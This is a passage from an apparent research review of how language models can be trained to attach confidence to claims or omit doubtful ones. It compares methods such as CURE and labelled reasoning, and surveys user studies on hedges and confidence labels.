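| Reward for true claims | 90.2 | 65.9 | 0.669 | 0.676 |

The published accuracy of Meta's model was 79.4% on LongFact and 47.1% on biographies. On FactBench, CURE reached 84.4% and Meta's model 77.1%. LitCab, a method that adjusts a model's word probabilities, left accuracy unchanged. These comparisons somewhat favour CURE, because VeriScore checked CURE's own list of claims directly but had to extract claims from the other models' prose.

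The fixed penalty per claim contributed little of the gain. The stage that used it added 0.4 points on LongFact, 1.2 on biographies and 1.9 on FactBench, while the confidence stage added 6.1, 15.5 and 4.4 points. The confidence stage taught the model no new facts, but it probably helped because of the 0.8 threshold, since a model that ranks its claims better will drop more of the false ones.

CURE's stated confidences are less reliable than its accuracy figures might suggest. On FactBench, their average squared error was 0.195. If that figure covers the same claims as the accuracy figure, a model that wrote 0.84 after every claim would have done better, with an error of about 0.13. Liu and Wang prefer AUROC because a constant confidence can look well calibrated while giving the reader no information. But AUROC measures only how well the confidences rank the claims, and a reader who sees 0.9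 will expect nine in ten such claims to be true.

The training method may explain the mismatch. The larger model sets each claim's confidence from the verdict on that claim alone: above 0.8 if the evidence supports it, around 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive, and near 0 if the claim is unsupported. These values teach the model being trained which claims are more likely to be true, but not to give 0.6 to a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true. On biographies, the final model didn't even rank claims better than the untrained model's word probabilities did.

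Liu and Wang measured the answers' coverage by recall rather than by the number of claims. On FactRBench, which lists facts that a good answer should contain, the trained model's recall stayed competitive with the untrained model's. Because recall counts only the facts on that list, it doesn't measure how many other true claims the threshold removed.

### Keeping doubtful reasoning out of the answer

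*Only Say What You Know* expresses confidence with labels instead of numbers, and keeps them in the model's reasoning. VeriScore checks each reasoning step, which is labelled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims has support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to imitate both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer, so it needs no checker when it answers new questions.

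The paper justifies the labels with the usual break-even rule, which sets the threshold by weighing the value of a true claim against the harm of a false one. But the researchers chose their threshold by trying several values and comparing the results, not by estimating that harm.

The study also retrained the same models with two earlier rewards: Meta's claim-share reward and Binary RAR, which gives credit only to answers with no detected error. The table gives averages over five tests.

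| Training | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Claim share | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Labelled reasoning | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

Labelled reasoning gave the highest precision and the highest F1@K on both models. Its F1@K was 69.1 on Qwen and 71.8 on Llama, while neither reward scored above 65.8 on Qwen or 68.1 on Llama. A further stage, in which Qwen3-14B guided the smaller Qwen model word by word, recovered some of the lost recall and raised the smaller model's F1@K to 70.6.

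Under Binary RAR, Llama's recall rose by 13 points and its precision hardly changed, almost exactly as under the claim-share reward. This is surprising, because a reward that gives full marks for saying nothing should not make a model say more. Something the two runs shared, possibly the preliminary training that taught the Llama models to reason before answering, may have mattered more than either reward.

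The labels help only if the model acts on them. Qwen3-14B's average F1@K was 67.5 before training and 68.0 when the model learned to label its reasoning but kept its original answers. Learning only the shortened answers gave 69.7, and learning both the labels and the shortened answers gave 73.1. Switching some labels from unreliable to reliable made the final answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

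The three Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall fell far less, partly because F1@K caps recall. An answer with 2K supported claims can lose half of them without losing any recall, so the score may not reflect a large loss of true detail.

### What "probably" says about a model's confidence

A number after every claim is awkward in prose, so a developer might prefer words such as "probably" and "possibly". That works only if a model uses each word for a consistent level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. They had each model answer each question several times and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of other answers that didn't contradict it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge the model used.

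The test compares a model's words with its own behaviour, so a model could pass even if it used "perhaps" differently from most people. The results were still weak. GPT-5's average confidence for a hedge on one set of questions differed from its confidence in later sentences by 0.11 on the same set and by 0.26 on other sets. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so the choice of hedge conveyed little about the model's confidence.

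Most models ranked their expressions fairly consistently across question sets, but largely because they were more confident in sentences without a hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Larger models used hedges more consistently, but their confidence differed less between hedges.

A hedge from these models therefore shows that there is some doubt, but not how much. In ordinary prose, marking all doubtful claims the same way would lose little information compared with using a scale of hedging words. Liu and Cohan didn't test models trained like CURE, which might learn to use hedging words more precisely. Later training with a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores could undo that precision.

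The measure counts a model as confident even when it repeats the same mistake every time, so a perfect match between the model's words and this confidence wouldn't guarantee that its unhedged claims were true.

### A labelled guess or a gap

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, directly compared labelling with omission. The 148 participants, all employees of one company, were given biographies from the FActScore study, in which 43% of the claims were false on average. Each participant saw one of five versions, then judged whether a statement about the biography's subject was correct, with a Wikipedia link available for checking.

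| Version of the biography | Correct judgements (%) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78 | 3.22 |
| False claims highlighted | 66 | 3.23 |
| True claims highlighted | 78 | 3.31 |
| False claims removed | 86 | 3.87 |
| False claims made vague | 90 | 3.87 |

Removing false claims or making them vague led to significantly better judgements than highlighting them. The differences from the unchanged biography were not significant. People who saw false claims highlighted opened the Wikipedia link least often (37%, compared with 58% for the unchanged version), though this difference could also be due to chance.

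Do and Geyer used verdicts from human fact-checkers, so the omissions removed false claims and kept true ones. A model's own confidence is much less accurate. CURE's AUROC on biographies means that if you pick one true claim and one false claim at random, the false one has higher confidence about a third of the time. Using any confidence threshold would delete some true claims and keep some false ones, and the reader couldn't see what was missing.

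Some evidence also favours labels. In two experiments with 208 people, reported in *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted answers that used colours to show how factual each phrase was likely to be, and found them easier to check. But preference and ease of checking are weaker evidence than correct judgements would be, and the study didn't compare labelling doubtful claims with omitting them.

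Readers may also pay little attention to a confidence label. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Many of the answers were marked with high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. When they learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.42 points on average, and high confidence made the drop larger.

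Readers can also misinterpret the confidence numbers. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who interpreted a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the facts. Giving a confidence for each claim avoids confusion about the share of the answer that is right, but a reader may still think "0.9" means the system checked the claim when it did not.

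Whether a model should show a doubtful claim with a confidence score or leave it out depends on whether the reader will check it. Someone collecting leads can use a guess marked 0.5, and loses a true claim half the time if the model omits such guesses. Someone who wants a drug dose and ignores the confidence score is safer if the model leaves out a doubtful dose, especially if the answer says that the dose is missing. CURE applies its threshold after training, so a developer can show doubtful claims in one product and hide them in another without retraining the model.
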